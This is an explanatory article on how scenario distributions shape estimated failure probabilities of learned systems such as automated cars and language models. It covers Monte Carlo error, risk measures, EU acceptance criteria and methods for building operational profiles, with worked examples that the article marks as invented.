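# Estimating how often a learned system fails, and how the choice of scenarios changes the answer

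## Scenarios, their distribution and the probability of failure

A learned system, such as the driving software of an automated vehicle or a language model, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its failure probability is the chance that it fails in a situation picked at random from those expected in use. Engineers estimate this probability to help decide whether a system is fit for release. It is an average over situations, so it depends on how often each situation occurs as well as on the system itself. The same driving software can have a failure probability several times higher in a rainy city centre than in a quiet suburb.

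### Scenarios and failures

A scenario is one concrete situation and how it develops over time. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from research on automated driving, in which a scenario is the development between several scenes and a scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them. The paper also distinguishes three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary words, such as "a person steps out from behind a parked car". A logical scenario gives ranges for the quantities involved, such as a speed between 20 and 50 km/h. A concrete scenario fixes every quantity, so a logical scenario is a class of concrete ones. For a language model, a scenario is a conversation or task up to the point where the model responds.

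The system's own actions affect how a scenario unfolds, so we need to specify what is random in it. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) use disturbances, which are random inputs at each time step, such as sensor noise or another driver's swerve. They assign probabilities to the starting state and to each disturbance given the current state. Multiplying these by the probabilities of the system's responses and of the resulting changes in the surroundings gives the probability of the whole course of events. A cautious car and a hasty one will therefore produce different courses of events on the same street, so a fair comparison uses the same starting states and the same rule for generating disturbances for both.

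An assessor has to choose what counts as a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines it as any violation of a written safety specification. One specification in the survey requires that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. For automated vehicles, Zhao and colleagues count a crash, a death, a near miss or a human taking back control as a failure, depending on what the assessor wants to know. Near misses are far more common than deaths, so a failure probability means little unless we know which event it refers to. Severity, the amount of harm the event does, is a separate quantity.

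*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines failure more narrowly, as the end of an intended behaviour of a component or system because of a fault. If a car hits someone because its software, working exactly as built, recognised the person too late, that is a failure in the statistical sense. The regulation, however, treats a missed detection as a "functional insufficiency", under the heading of operational safety.

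### Conditions and their frequencies

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The regulation's definition mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features, but it doesn't include how often these conditions occur. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended several neighbouring definitions but did not change this one. It also added tests for automated parking, in which testers place a small object behind a curve, on a ramp or in the middle of a parking space. The tests don't specify how often a parking car would encounter an object in these places.

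A scenario distribution assigns each scenario a probability, the relative frequency with which someone assumes the system will encounter it. Software engineers call this an operational profile, and Zhao and colleagues describe a design domain as an operational profile without its distribution. For example, two taxi firms might both run cars designed for any street in one city, at any hour and in any weather. If one firm mainly carries commuters by day and the other mainly carries people home from bars, their cars share a design domain but have different scenario distributions.

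*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), a paper on how such models should be assessed, calls for probabilities within an automated vehicle's design domain, not just a list of possible scenarios. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) likewise proposes adding a probability of occurrence to the conditions in a design domain, though it concedes that the task looks unmanageable at first.

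Any claim about failure probability applies to a particular distribution of scenarios, called the target distribution. The test distribution is the one the tests came from. The two can be close when a company tests its cars on the roads, at the hours and in the weather of the planned service, but they usually differ greatly when engineers pick scenarios that look dangerous.

### The formula

Write x for a scenario and p(x) for its probability density under the target distribution. Let F(x) equal 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is

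P = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx

with the integral running over all scenarios in the design domain. In words, P is the total probability of the scenarios in which the system fails. A system that makes random choices, as a language model does when it samples its answer, may fail on one occasion and succeed on the next in an identical scenario. F(x) is then the chance of failure in x, a number anywhere between 0 and 1, and the formula is otherwise unchanged.

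Nobody can evaluate this integral directly for a complex system, since there are far too many scenarios. A more practical form groups them into classes that do not overlap and together cover everything. If class i has share pᵢ of the distribution and the system fails in a fraction rᵢ of the scenarios in that class, then

P = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

The fraction rᵢ is the conditional failure rate of class i. The share of scenarios in each class depends on where and how the system is used, while the conditional failure rates depend mostly on the system.

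A conditional failure rate, meaning the rate within one class of scenarios, depends mostly on the system but also on the mix of scenarios in the class, because it is an average over them. Suppose a car hits the pedestrian in 0.2% of the cases where it approaches slowly and 1.8% of those where it approaches fast. With equal numbers of each, the rate for the class is 1%. If four approaches in five are slow, the rate drops to about 0.5%, although the car is the same. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of systems that combine several language models, therefore recommends grouping equally difficult scenarios into classes. It suggests sorting them by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available to the model.

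### An invented example

In this example with invented figures, an automated car meets three classes of scenario: ordinary driving, heavy rain at night, and a person stepping out from behind a parked car. If the person steps out on a rainy night, the scenario counts only in the last class. A failure is a collision. The conditional failure rates for the three classes are one in a million (10⁻⁶), one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴) and one in a hundred (10⁻²), respectively, and the mix of scenarios within each class stays fixed.

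The car might drive in a suburb, where the three classes make up 98%, 1.99% and 0.01% of scenarios, or in a city centre with more rain and more parked cars, where they make up 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%. It might also go through a test suite that gives each class a third of the tests. The table multiplies each class's share by its conditional failure rate and gives the result as expected failures per million scenarios.

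| Class | Conditional failure rate | Suburb | City centre | Test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 10⁻⁶ | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Heavy rain at night | 10⁻⁴ | 1.99 | 9.90 | 33.3 |
| Person stepping out | 10⁻² | 1.00 | 10.0 | 3,333 |
| All scenarios | | 3.97 | 20.8 | 3,367 |

The same car, running the same software, has a failure probability of about 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ in the suburb (about one failure in 250,000 scenarios), 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ in the city centre (one in 48,000) and 3.4 × 10⁻³ in the test suite (one in 300).

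In the suburb, a person steps out in one scenario out of ten thousand, but these scenarios account for a quarter of the risk. In the city centre, they make up one scenario in a thousand and account for about half. A small error in their share can therefore change the estimate substantially. If the suburban share were 0.02% instead of 0.01%, and the share of ordinary driving were smaller by the same amount, the total risk would rise by about 25%. Shifting 0.01 percentage points between ordinary driving and rainy nights would change it by only about 0.25%.

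Measured scores for language models show the same dependence. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the user could expect errors on about 13% of all questions, by weighted average. If the proportions are reversed, the figure is about 41%. These mixes are illustrative, as were those in the evaluation, because nobody had measured what users actually ask.

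### The Monte Carlo estimate

The most direct way to estimate P is to draw N scenarios independently from the target distribution, run the system through each, and divide the number of failures, k, by N. This ratio, k/N, is the Monte Carlo estimate. It requires no knowledge of how the system works, and its expected value is P.

Any single estimate will miss by some amount. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, is √(P(1 − P)/N). For small P, dividing this by P gives a relative error of about

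1/√(NP)

The expected number of failures in N tests is NP, and the precision of the estimate depends on this number rather than on N alone. For a fixed N, the absolute error shrinks as P gets smaller, but more slowly than P does, so the error relative to P grows.

In a worked example by Zhao and colleagues, 17 of 500 road scenarios produce near misses. The estimated near-miss rate is 3.4%, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly a quarter of the estimate, which is precise enough for many purposes. If the event had been a collision at the invented suburban rate, 500 scenarios would have produced 0.002 failures on average, and the estimate would almost always have been zero. Such a zero is weak evidence, and a tester needs a confidence bound to quantify how weak it is.

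A million suburban scenarios would produce about four collisions, so the estimated collision rate would typically be off by half its true value. Only about a hundred of these scenarios would involve a person stepping out, and they would yield one collision on average, so testers would be estimating a quarter of the risk from about one event. Reducing the relative error of the total to 10% takes about a hundred expected failures, which means some 25 million scenarios in the suburb and 5 million in the city centre. Delecki and colleagues note that failures with a probability near one in a billion may require billions of samples. At that probability, a billion samples would give about one expected failure, and a relative error of 10% would take about a hundred billion.

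These calculations assume that the draws are independent and that P stays constant. Zhao and colleagues point out that software updates and changing surroundings can break such assumptions on real roads, though the calculation may remain a useful approximation. Plain sampling needs many draws, which is the main reason to draw dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correct the result with importance weights. Each weight is a scenario's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the test distribution.

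### Whether, how often, and where

People who report test results often confuse three questions: whether the system can fail at all, how often it fails in operation, and how often it fails in a test suite.

One example is enough to show that a system can fail. Corso and colleagues call the search for such an example falsification, and their formal definition of it does not use the scenario's probability. They treat the search for the most likely failure as a separate task. That search uses the distribution but returns a single scenario, which may account for only a small part of the total probability of failure. Delecki and colleagues object that falsification methods tend to converge on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. A search that finds no failure also doesn't show that none exists, unless it covered every possibility.

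The invented test suite is good at finding failures. Its 300 tests include 100 encounters with a person stepping out, and have about a 64% chance of producing at least one collision, compared with about 0.1% for 300 scenarios drawn from suburban operation. But this advantage depends on where the fault lies. Zhao and colleagues analyse a system with one fault, confined to one of n classes. They assume that testers divide their effort equally among the classes, and that a test within the faulty class is as likely to trigger the fault as ordinary operation in that class. Equal division then does better than sampling from operation if the faulty class makes up much less than 1/n of operation, and worse if it makes up much more. If a fault occurred only in ordinary driving, a third of the tests in the invented suite could reveal it, compared with 98% of those drawn from suburban operation.

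Counting the faults found in a system also doesn't measure how often it will fail in use. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which E. Adams found that over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Engineers could repair many of these faults without making users much safer.

The failure rate in a test suite depends on the proportions of scenarios its designers chose. The invented suite overstates the suburban failure probability by a factor of about 850, and a suite of only ordinary driving would understate it by a factor of four. A fixed suite can also rank two versions of a system incorrectly, even though both face the same tests. Suppose an update halves the car's collision rate when a person steps out and triples it in heavy rain at night. The suite's failure rate falls by almost half, from 3.4 × 10⁻³ to 1.8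 × 10⁻³. In the suburb, the failure probability nearly doubles, from 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, so engineers who trusted the suite would release a car that is more likely to collide there.

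## Measures of risk and success across scenarios

A failure probability gives every failure the same weight, so a scraped bumper counts as much as a death. It also treats all successes alike, whether the car passed a pedestrian at two metres or at two centimetres. Assessors who want to keep this information replace the yes-or-no F(x) with a number L(x), the loss in scenario x, and summarise the losses across the scenario distribution. The simplest summary is the mean:

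E[L] = ∫ L(x) p(x) dx

If L(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this equals the failure probability. The success rate, 1 − P, contains the same information but makes differences between reliable systems hard to see. The invented car succeeds in 99.9996% of suburban scenarios and 99.998% of city-centre ones. These rates look almost equal, but the car collides five times as often in the city centre.

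### Margin to failure

A margin m(x) measures how far the system stayed from failing. For a car, it could be the smallest distance to another road user during the scenario. In their work on neural-network controllers, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) give each run a "robustness value" for how much it met or violated the specification by, and compute risk measures from these values. Three hundred suburban runs would almost certainly contain no collision, but they would give 300 distances. If these shrank after an update, engineers could see the change before the car hit anyone.

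A margin can also be a length of time. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The car must avoid a road user who cuts into its lane if the time to collision at that moment is above

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β the maximum deceleration, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car with belted passengers, the regulation's values give a threshold of 0.71 seconds at 20 km/h and 1.64 seconds at 60 km/h. For the duty to apply, the other road user must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

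The mean margin, ∫ m(x) p(x) dx, can hide failures, because large margins in some scenarios offset collisions in others. A car that stays 3 metres away in 99 scenarios out of 100 and hits someone in the last has a mean margin of 2.97 metres. That is higher than the mean margin of a car that always stays 1 metre away and never hits anyone.

### Expected severity

If s(x) is the harm done when the system fails in scenario x, the expected severity per scenario is

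E[S] = ∫ F(x) s(x) p(x) dx

Expected severity per scenario equals the failure probability multiplied by the mean severity of a failure. Suppose cars A and B both collide four times per million scenarios. A tenth of A's collisions and half of B's seriously injure someone, and the rest only damage property. If property damage scores 1 and a serious injury scores 100, the expected severity per million scenarios is about 44 for A and 202 for B.

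The scores are a judgement about how much worse one harm is than another, and changing them can change the ranking. A third car with 20 collisions per million, none of them injuring anyone, would score 20 and be the best of the three. But if a serious injury scored only 10, A would score 7.6 and B 22, so A would be best. Expected severity also doesn't distinguish a hundred dented doors from one serious injury if the injury scores a hundred times as much as a dented door.

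The EU regulation takes collision severity into account when a pedestrian is hard to see. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If the pedestrian is hidden, such as by a parked car, the car only has to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. A car that hits the pedestrian could therefore meet this requirement and still add to a count of collisions.

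### Quantiles, the worst few percent and the worst case

A quantile, which finance calls value at risk, is a level of loss that a chosen share of scenarios does not exceed. At level α it is

q(α) = the smallest value v for which Pr(L ≤ v) ≥ α

A quantile ignores how bad the losses beyond it are. Conditional value at risk includes them by taking the mean of the worst 1 − α of outcomes:

CVaR(α) = (1/(1 − α)) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from α to 1

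Conditional value at risk, the mean loss over a chosen worst share of scenarios, discards the spread of losses within that share and everything outside it. The worst case is the largest loss L(x) over all feasible scenarios x, and it discards every other value. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) shows how to bound the mean, the quantile, the conditional value at risk and the failure probability from a finite number of simulated robot runs.

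The table applies these measures to cars A and B, with a serious injury scored at 100.

| Measure | Car A | Car B | Depends on how often scenarios occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per million scenarios | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Expected severity per million scenarios | 44 | 202 | Yes |
| Quantile at 99% | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Quantile at 99.9999% | 1 | 100 | Yes |
| Mean of the worst one in a million | 40.6 | 100 | Yes |
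| Worst case | 100 | 100 | No |

The 99% quantile is zero for both cars because far fewer than 1% of scenarios end in a collision. Conditional value at risk at 99% would just be the expected severity multiplied by 100, since the worst 1% of scenarios includes every collision. For rare failures, these measures add information only at levels as extreme as the failures, or when an assessor applies them to margins.

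The worst case depends only on which scenarios are feasible. Adding a fatal scenario that occurs once in a trillion would raise it and leave the other measures almost unchanged. If the set includes a person stepping out one metre in front of a moving car, every car has the same worst case, so the measure can't be used to compare them. The EU regulation limits the duty to avoid collisions to "reasonably foreseeable" situations, so a judgement about frequency helps decide which scenarios count. The worst case over several possible scenario distributions is a different quantity, because it is the worst of the averages for each distribution.

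### A better average with a worse rare class

An average can improve while one group of road users becomes less safe. Suppose an update to the invented car cuts its collision rate in heavy rain at night by three quarters but doubles the rate when a person steps out. In the suburb, the expected number of collisions per million scenarios falls from 3.97 to 3.48, which mostly benefits people other than pedestrians. The number involving a person stepping out rises from one to two.

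Reporting conditional failure rates alongside the average makes such a change visible. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a design domain into situations using conditions such as rain, wind and time of day, and estimate a failure rate for each situation as well as the weighted average. When they tried this on software that detects people in road images, the separate estimates revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a pooled rate had hidden. The drawback is that each situation needs its own evidence, and the number of situations grows quickly as conditions are added. Three conditions with two values each make eight situations.

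### Noise thresholds and severity in a driving model

In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) measure when a driving model starts to fail and how badly. They tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that takes camera images and produces a planned path and a short written explanation. They ran it on 1,996 clips of real driving, once under each of eight disturbances: four strengths of random image noise, darkening, brightening, and two densities of fog. This gave 15,968 disturbed runs to compare with undisturbed ones.

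The noise threshold for each type of scenario was the strongest of four tested levels (10, 30, 50 and 70) at which the path's mean error stayed within 15% of its value without noise. The threshold was 50 over all clips and for keeping in lane and following a vehicle, but 70 for passing, turning right, stop signals and intersections.

These differences are uncertain. When the clips were resampled at random, the threshold came out at 70 in only 56% of resamples for stop signals and 58% for intersections. For the clips with a classified scenario type, the mean error at noise level 70 was 2.214 metres, half a centimetre over the limit of 2.209, so the overall threshold stayed at 50. The limit is also relative to the undisturbed error, which was 2.47 metres at stop signals and 1.31 metres in lane keeping, so the model could add 37 centimetres of error at stop signals but only 20 in lane keeping.

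The severity analysis covered the 5,443 runs in which the disturbance changed the written explanation. In these runs the path moved by 21.8 metres on the study's distance measure, compared with about 4.1 metres in runs where the explanation stayed the same. A statistical clustering method sorted the 5,443 runs into six bands, with mean deviations from 5.3 to 124.2 metres. About 5% of the runs fell in the two bands with the largest deviations. The strongest noise and the strongest brightening had similar mean deviations, 23.3 and 21.0 metres, but the share of runs in the top two bands was 7.5% for the noise and 4.9% for the brightening.

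| Scenario type | Noise threshold | Changed runs in the top two bands | All disturbed runs in the top two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 50 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Passing | 70 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Stop signal | 70 | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Intersection | 70 | 8.8% | 3.1% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's counts. Stop signals have the highest share of severe cases among runs where the explanation changed, but intersections have a slightly higher share among all runs because the explanation changed more often there. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that failures at intersections and stop signals are rare but severe. If a changed explanation is the sign of failure, the counts don't support calling failures at intersections rare, since the explanation changed in 36% of runs there and 26% in lane keeping.

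The study shows that a high noise threshold doesn't guarantee mild failures. Its results don't measure how often the model would cause harm on the road, because the authors chose the mix of disturbances and measured deviations in a planned path rather than collisions. They tested one model on one dataset, and both authors work for NVIDIA, which published the data.

### Units and repeated use

A failure rate can be measured per scenario, mile, hour, trip or query, and the choice of unit affects comparisons. Suppose the invented car meets two scenarios per mile in the suburb at 30 mph, and ten per mile in the city centre at 10 mph. The city centre is then about 5 times as risky as the suburb per scenario, 26 times per mile and 9 times per hour. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a probability per discrete trial, such as a trip or scenario, from a rate over continuous exposure, such as miles or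 hours. They don't settle which unit is best for automated vehicles, because that depends on how the data were collected and whether the statistical model's assumptions hold for that unit.

If a system fails with probability p in each use, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The hypothetical car has about a four-in-a-million chance of a collision in each suburban scenario, so its chance of at least one collision over 250,000 such scenarios is about 63%. A language model that fails on one query in a thousand would fail at least once in about 2% of 20-query conversations.

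The formula assumes that p is the same in every use and that the uses are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances in the others. Suppose a model always answers the same 1% of questions wrongly and the rest correctly. A user who asks 100 unrelated questions has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, but a user who asks one question 100 times has only a 1% chance. The second user will get either no wrong answers or 100. The expected number of failures is Np in both cases. The chance of at least one failure never exceeds Np, even if the uses are dependent.

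### Acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion is the result a system must achieve before release. It can be a fixed target, a comparison with human drivers or an existing system, or a separate limit for each hazard. The EU regulation on EUR-Lex contains all three, and the European Commission's March 2026 amendment did not change the provisions described here.

The fixed target is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. It is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that doing so leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. A thousand cars running ten hours a day at this rate would have about a 31% chance of at least one death in a year, assuming deaths occur independently. At the speeds and scenario rates assumed above, the invented car would meet the target only if no more than about one collision in 2,400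 were fatal in the suburb, or about one in 21,000 in the city centre.

The regulation also requires a comparison with manually driven vehicles, overall and for each safety-relevant scenario. The update that made the invented car safer on average could pass the overall comparison but fail the comparison for people stepping out. The required reduction in impact speed for hidden pedestrians is a limit for a single hazard. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose two limits for each scenario type, one on noise and one on the share of severe failures, but they don't derive the second from an acceptable level of risk to society.

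International rules put less weight on numerical limits. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted driverless-vehicle rules built around a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose "no unreasonable risk" (UN News, 2026). Japan's representative had told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a regulation-tracking website.

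## How a scenario distribution is built

The shares in the invented suburb and city centre are assumptions. For a real service, someone has to estimate them, and the method comes from 1980s software engineering.

### Musa's operational profile

In a 1987 book, John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and two co-authors described the operational profile, which is the software engineer's term for a scenario distribution. Musa (1996) recalls in *The Operational Profile* that the aim was to make testing as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would reflect real use.

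Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, describe how to test software against a profile. Testers choose test cases in the proportions it gives, record the running time between failures, and continue until the failure rate is low enough. If they choose strictly at random from the profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field. Skipping near-repeats saves time but makes failures more frequent than in operation. In one of the paper's examples, the test rate is twice the field rate, so Musa and Ackerman halve it to predict performance in use.

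Musa's *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article for testers on StickyMinds, describes a call-forwarding service adapted from an AT&T project. Fax processing received 85 of the 500 test cases, or 17%, matching its share of use in the profile. Within each operation, testers chose among types of input, such as calls to local numbers, with equal probability. The test cases therefore reflected how often each operation was used, but not how often each type of input occurred within it. Musa suggests taking the frequencies from an earlier release, the business case for the product or field data, and estimating them if none of these is available. He considers a profile with errors far better than none.

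A book from the National Academies Press describes usage models that include the order of operations, which a list alone leaves out. Engineers list the states a system can be in and give each possible move between states a probability, which makes the model a Markov chain. Simulating the chain produces whole sequences of use rather than isolated inputs.

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) extends the idea to learned systems with a continuous space of inputs. It treats the profile as a probability density, the p(x) in the formula for failure probability. Nobody can list every image a camera might record, so the density has to come from a model with a manageable number of parameters.

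### Choosing parameters and ranges

Standards provide a starting list of parameters. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes OpenODD, a format from the standards association ASAM that sorts conditions into scenery (such as road type), environment (such as weather and light), and dynamic objects (such as vehicles and pedestrians). Its restrictive mode excludes any unlisted condition and its permissive mode includes it, so if engineers forget to list snow, the mode determines whether the design domain contains it.

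Each type of scenario also needs its own parameters. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (2022) gives a common set for a car ahead that slows down: how much speed it loses, its final speed, how long the scenario lasts, and the initial time gap to the following car. The paper's own method extracts parameters from recordings with singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation. The four parameters in the common set leave out much that could matter, such as a wet road. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at one car company, who noted that even simple cases need many parameters.

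The next step is to decide which values can occur. Separate ranges are not enough, because some combinations are impossible. A car can't take a very tight turn at high speed, for example, although it can do either alone. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the feasible region from recorded conditions. Their method places a smooth bump around each recorded point and combines the bumps into a score between 0 and 1:

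α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

Here αᵢ(x) is the height at x of the bump around point i. The score is high near recorded points, and x belongs to the region if its score reaches a threshold. The method uses held-out recordings to set this threshold so that the region wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of valid conditions. If engineers supply points known to lie outside the domain, the method shrinks nearby bumps until those points score low.

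The team tested the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems with known domains. With the threshold set to exclude up to 10% of valid recorded conditions, over 99% of the test points the method accepted were inside the known domain. But it accepted only 59% of the points inside the domain for one system and 46% for the other, because the recordings contained no data from large parts of the domain.

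The resulting design domain doesn't show how often each condition occurs. The method merges repeated visits to the same condition, so a state recorded a thousand times affects the domain no more than one recorded once. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the domain also shows where data exist rather than where operation is safe. It includes dangerous conditions if they appear in the data. The tests didn't cover a change in conditions between development and use.

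### Where the frequencies come from

Frequencies come from operating records or public figures on exposure, but the event count and the exposure needed to calculate a rate often come from different sources. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses the US road-safety regulator's file of reported crashes, which contains no mileage. For that, the paper relies on figures published by the robotaxi company Waymo, which reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver in four metropolitan areas up to December 2025. The paper excludes Atlanta, Miami and several other cities from its crash rates because it lacks reliable mileage for them, although the file lists Waymo crashes there. Even where total mileage is available, it doesn't show how much of the driving took place in rain or after dark. Weather archives and traffic counts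 can help estimate those shares.

Every source distorts the frequencies in its own way.

| Source | Over-represents | Omits |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic recordings | Ordinary driving; the places, seasons and drivers in the study | Most rare events; areas where nobody recorded |
| Crash databases | Situations that end badly; crashes that someone had to report | Uneventful driving, and so exposure |
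| Expert catalogues | Known hazards and memorable accidents | Routine operation, surprises, and usually frequencies |
| Simulated traffic | Behaviour that the modellers expected or had data for | Behaviour missing from the model |
| Logs of an earlier system | That system's users, routes and conditions | Uses it refused or couldn't handle; people who avoided it |

According to the review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), parameter distributions usually come from naturalistic recordings, in which instruments log everyday driving. Other studies in the review assume that every value within a range is equally likely. This is convenient for generating tests, but it makes a pedestrian walking at 1 km/h as likely as one walking at 5 km/h.

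Crash databases give the most misleading frequencies. In the invented suburb, a person steps out in 0.01% of scenarios but in about 25% of collisions, so an analyst who treated crash records as a sample of driving would overestimate the share of such encounters about 2,500-fold. The analyst could recover the number of encounters by dividing the number of these crashes by the fraction of these encounters that end in a crash, but only if that fraction were already known for the vehicles in the database.

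Logs of an earlier system are the closest match to the intended use if the new system will serve the same users. For a language model, the logs would need to cover combinations of purpose, language, expertise, conversation history and document type. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* notes that these logs may contain few examples of important groups of tasks, that privacy restricts what developers can use, and that users who leave feedback may not be typical. A public set of questions is only a proxy for the intended use until someone establishes how the two are related.

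### Conditions that occur together

The separate frequencies of rain, darkness and traffic don't determine how often all three occur together. Suppose 5% of scenarios in the invented suburb have heavy rain, 20% are in the dark and 15% have dense traffic. If these conditions were independent, multiplying the three shares would give the share of scenarios with all three.

In the example, however, about 2% of scenarios combine heavy rain and darkness, so heavy rain falls in 10% of the dark scenarios rather than 5%. The share of these dark, rainy scenarios that also have dense traffic depends on when the car operates. It might be 40% for an evening service, where most of them fall in the rush hour, and 3% for a service that does its night driving after midnight.

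| Assumption | Calculation | Joint share |
|---|---|---|
| All three independent | 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.15 | 0.15% |
| Evening service | 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.40 | 0.80% |
| After-midnight service | 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.03 | 0.06% |

Both services can have the same overall shares of rain, darkness and dense traffic. Assuming that these conditions are independent understates how often they occur together for the evening service by a factor of more than five, and overstates it for the other service by a factor of 2.5. The failure-rate method of Herd and colleagues, in its general form, calculates the frequency of each situation by multiplying the frequencies of its conditions, so it has this problem wherever the conditions are not independent.

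For continuous quantities, engineers often use a copula, a function that describes how parameters vary together, separately from how each varies alone. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example for scenarios in which another road user intrudes into the car's path. It first fits a distribution to each parameter and then estimates the dependence between them. The correlation was 0.24 between the depth of the intrusion and the intruder's offset, and −0.01 between the intruder's orientation and the car's own speed. Treating orientation and speed as independent would change little, but treating depth and offset as independent would put deep intrusions at the wrong offsets.

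The example uses a Gaussian copula, which describes each pair with a single correlation. This can fail for extremes because, unless the correlation is perfect, the model makes two extreme values less likely to coincide the further out they lie. It also can't represent two distinct patterns, such as drivers who cut in gently with plenty of room and drivers who cut in sharply with little. *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (2025) combines several Gaussian components to allow for such patterns. The authors compared this model with simpler ones on real driving data for two scenarios from a UN vehicle regulation and call the results promising.

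### Combinations nobody has recorded

Even a long log can miss rare classes of scenario. A log of 10,000 independent scenarios from the invented suburb would contain one person stepping out on average, but would have a 37% chance of containing none. If it contained none, an engineer who gave unrecorded classes a share of zero would leave a quarter of the car's risk out of the estimate. In the road images used by Herd and colleagues, only 22 of 24,650 labelled people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, and the detector missed 17 of them. The same images included only one truck on a foggy night.

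Kernel density estimation spreads the probability of each recorded scenario over similar ones by placing a small distribution around every data point and averaging these distributions. A width setting controls how far the probability spreads, and it is usually larger when data are scarce. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* reports that with a smaller data set the estimate begins to look like an ordinary Gaussian curve. When there are few recordings, the shape of the distribution therefore comes largely from the method.

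For classes of scenario, *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses an imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives each class an interval instead of a single share. A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about a set of shares that add up to one. The analyst fixes only the total weight s of the prior belief and lets it fall on any class. If m of M logged cases belong to a class, its expected share lies between

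m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s)

With s = 2 and 10,000 logged scenarios, a class with no recorded cases gets an interval from 0 to 0.02%, and a class with one case gets 0.01% to 0.03%. The first interval contains the true suburban share of people stepping out, even though the log contains no such cases. But the model only gives intervals for classes on the analyst's list, so a falling tree has no interval if nobody thought to include it.

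### Measuring how well a suite represents its target

Once engineers have a distribution, they can check whether a set of test scenarios matches it. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this when engineers know the target frequencies only as intervals.

The method divides operation into K categories and starts with a prior guess yₖ for the share of each. A number n₀, the prior strength, expresses how many observations the guess is worth. If cₖ of n scenarios observed in operation belong to category k, the updated share is

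(n₀yₖ + cₖ)/(n₀ + n)

The analyst can use a range of prior strengths, such as the 5 to 20 in the paper's example. Suppose the prior guess for a category's share is 10%, and 4 of 100 observed scenarios belong to it. The updated share is then between 4.3% (at strength 5) and 5.0% (at strength 20). This interval reflects uncertainty about the prior's strength but not sampling error, and 4 cases in 100 are compatible with a true share from about 1% to 10%.

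The method then measures how far the suite's shares πₖ lie from the updated shares θₖ. Its main measure is the total variation distance:

D = ½ (|π₁ − θ₁| + |π₂ − θ₂| + … + |π_K − θ_K|)

D is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any group of categories. It is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they share no categories. Calculating D at both ends of the range of prior strengths gives an interval. The paper also reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

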